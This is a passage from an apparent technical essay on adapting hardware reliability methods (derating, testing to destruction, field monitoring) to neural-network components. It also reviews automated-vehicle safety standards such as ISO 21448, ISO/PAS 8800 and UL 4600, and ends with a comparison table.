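Derating works if the engineer can identify the stress and if reducing it never increases failures. Littlewood and Strigini argue that software normally meets neither condition, because its failures come from particular combinations of events. This objection applies only partly to neural networks, since their performance often declines gradually as a physical quantity such as distance or light changes.

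In the defocus tests by Pandey and colleagues, object detectors performed well up to 40 m and poorly at 60 m and beyond. A car that brakes at 6 m/s² after a half-second delay can stop within 40 m from 69 km/h. If its designers want to use only 80% of that distance, the limit is 61 km/h. This is ordinary derating, applied to speed instead of voltage. The margin only protects against failures caused by distance. If the network doesn't recognise a pedestrian 10 m away, the 8 m reserve doesn't help, though the slower car would hit them less hard.

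Written operating limits carry over to learned components because, as on a chip's data sheet, they state the conditions under which a claim of dependability holds. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) argues that no system is dependable under all conditions, so such claims have to be explicit. An operator who writes "daylight, wind below 8 m/s, battery above 14.2 V" can test inside those limits, enforce them with sensors and stop when a reading crosses one. The limits can't cover conditions nobody thought to measure, and a chip's data sheet has fewer such gaps.

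In testing to destruction, engineers raise the stress on a part until it breaks, examine it, strengthen the weakest point and repeat. The method doesn't need a law linking stress to lifetime, only the assumption that the weakness also matters in normal use. It suits learned components well because the test destroys nothing, a saved input reproduces the failure, and one correction can be applied to every copy. *Humanity's First Exam* is partly a search for such weaknesses, and Google is inviting the public to submit everyday questions that models still get wrong.

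The method finds failures but does not measure how often they occur in service. Littlewood and Strigini take the same view of stress tests for ordinary software, which they consider a debugging aid rather than a measure of dependability. The test can also find the limit of a specified quantity, such as the lowest voltage at which the drone can carry 10% extra weight. A search that finds no failure is weak evidence of reliability, since it may have missed the conditions that cause one.

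### Field monitoring

Chip makers learn from parts that customers return. This works because someone usually notices a broken part, and because the parts still in service are like those that failed. A network's mistakes, like silent data corruption, often go unnoticed, so an operator who counts only complaints will underestimate them. The operator has to check a random sample of outputs instead. If reviewers check 300 decisions a week and the usual error rate is 1%, they find about three errors. If the rate rose to 3%, they would find about nine, which would happen by chance in fewer than one week in 100 at the usual rate. A rise to 1.5% could go unnoticed for months.

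Field data matter more for a learned component than for a chip, because the learned component stays the same while its surroundings change. New road signs, new buildings or a city-wide blackout can raise the error rate of an unchanged network. A good record therefore applies only to past conditions. American telephone switches reportedly met a target of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage on 15 January 1990.

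A supplier that hosts the component may also change it without notice. *ClinEdge* found that the same system sometimes gave different answers to the same case on different dates. This may have been ordinary randomness or an update, and a user can't tell which without a version number. Operators should record the version with every error and start a new error count whenever the version changes.

### What the safety standards ask for

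Standards for automated vehicles call for an argument supported by several kinds of evidence and don't require developers to prove a failure rate by testing alone.

ISO 21448, the standard for systems that work as designed but not well enough, directs developers to find the conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour, reduce the risk from known conditions, search for unknown ones, and keep monitoring the system after release. This process nearly combines written limits, testing to failure and field monitoring.

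ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) covers the dangers from inadequate outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors. Hardware reliability methods were built for random hardware errors. An abstract of the committee draft lists what developers have to address, including safety requirements, the quality and completeness of data, architectural safeguards, testing, and the evidence for a safety argument. ISO describes the properties that can support a claim of "absence of unreasonable risk", but doesn't cover particular methods, such as deep neural networks, in detail.

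UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, calls for a safety case, a structured set of claims with arguments and evidence for each. Developers choose the technology and tests, and are expected to check through measurements in service whether the claims still hold. Philip Koopman, who commented on the Waymo stalls, helped write the standard.

Nobody knows how to convert a good argument into a failure rate, which is the weak point of this approach. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* explains that IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, highly recommends statistical testing for its most critical software but recognises how hard it is to demonstrate very high reliability that way. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that the standard's users still disagreed about what following its recommended practices proved. An argument for a learned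 component has the same problem, which arises again each time the component is retrained.

### The methods compared

| Method | Assumption behind it | Does a learned component meet it? | What it is good for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure-rate arithmetic | Failures occur at a steady rate | Only for a fixed version and a stable mix of inputs | Modest claims, up to about one failure per million hours for a large fleet |
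| Accelerated testing | A known law links stress to life | No | Skipping idle time and concentrating on known rare events |
| Burn-in | Some units are weaker than others | No, all copies are identical | The chips that run the network |
| Redundancy | Units fail for unrelated reasons | No for copies, partly for different models, largely for different sensors | Chip faults, diverse sensors, and stopping when two models disagree |
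| Failure mode analysis | Parts have known jobs and few ways to fail | Not inside the network | Tracing what each kind of wrong output does to the system |
| Derating | Less stress never means more failures | For some physical quantities, such as distance and light | Lower speed, written limits and margin in measured quantities |
| Testing to destruction | Weak points under stress also matter in normal use | Often | Finding failures and locating boundaries, but not rates |
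| Field monitoring | Users notice failures, and conditions stay similar | Not without sampling, and conditions do change | Detecting changes in the world, with a new count for each version |
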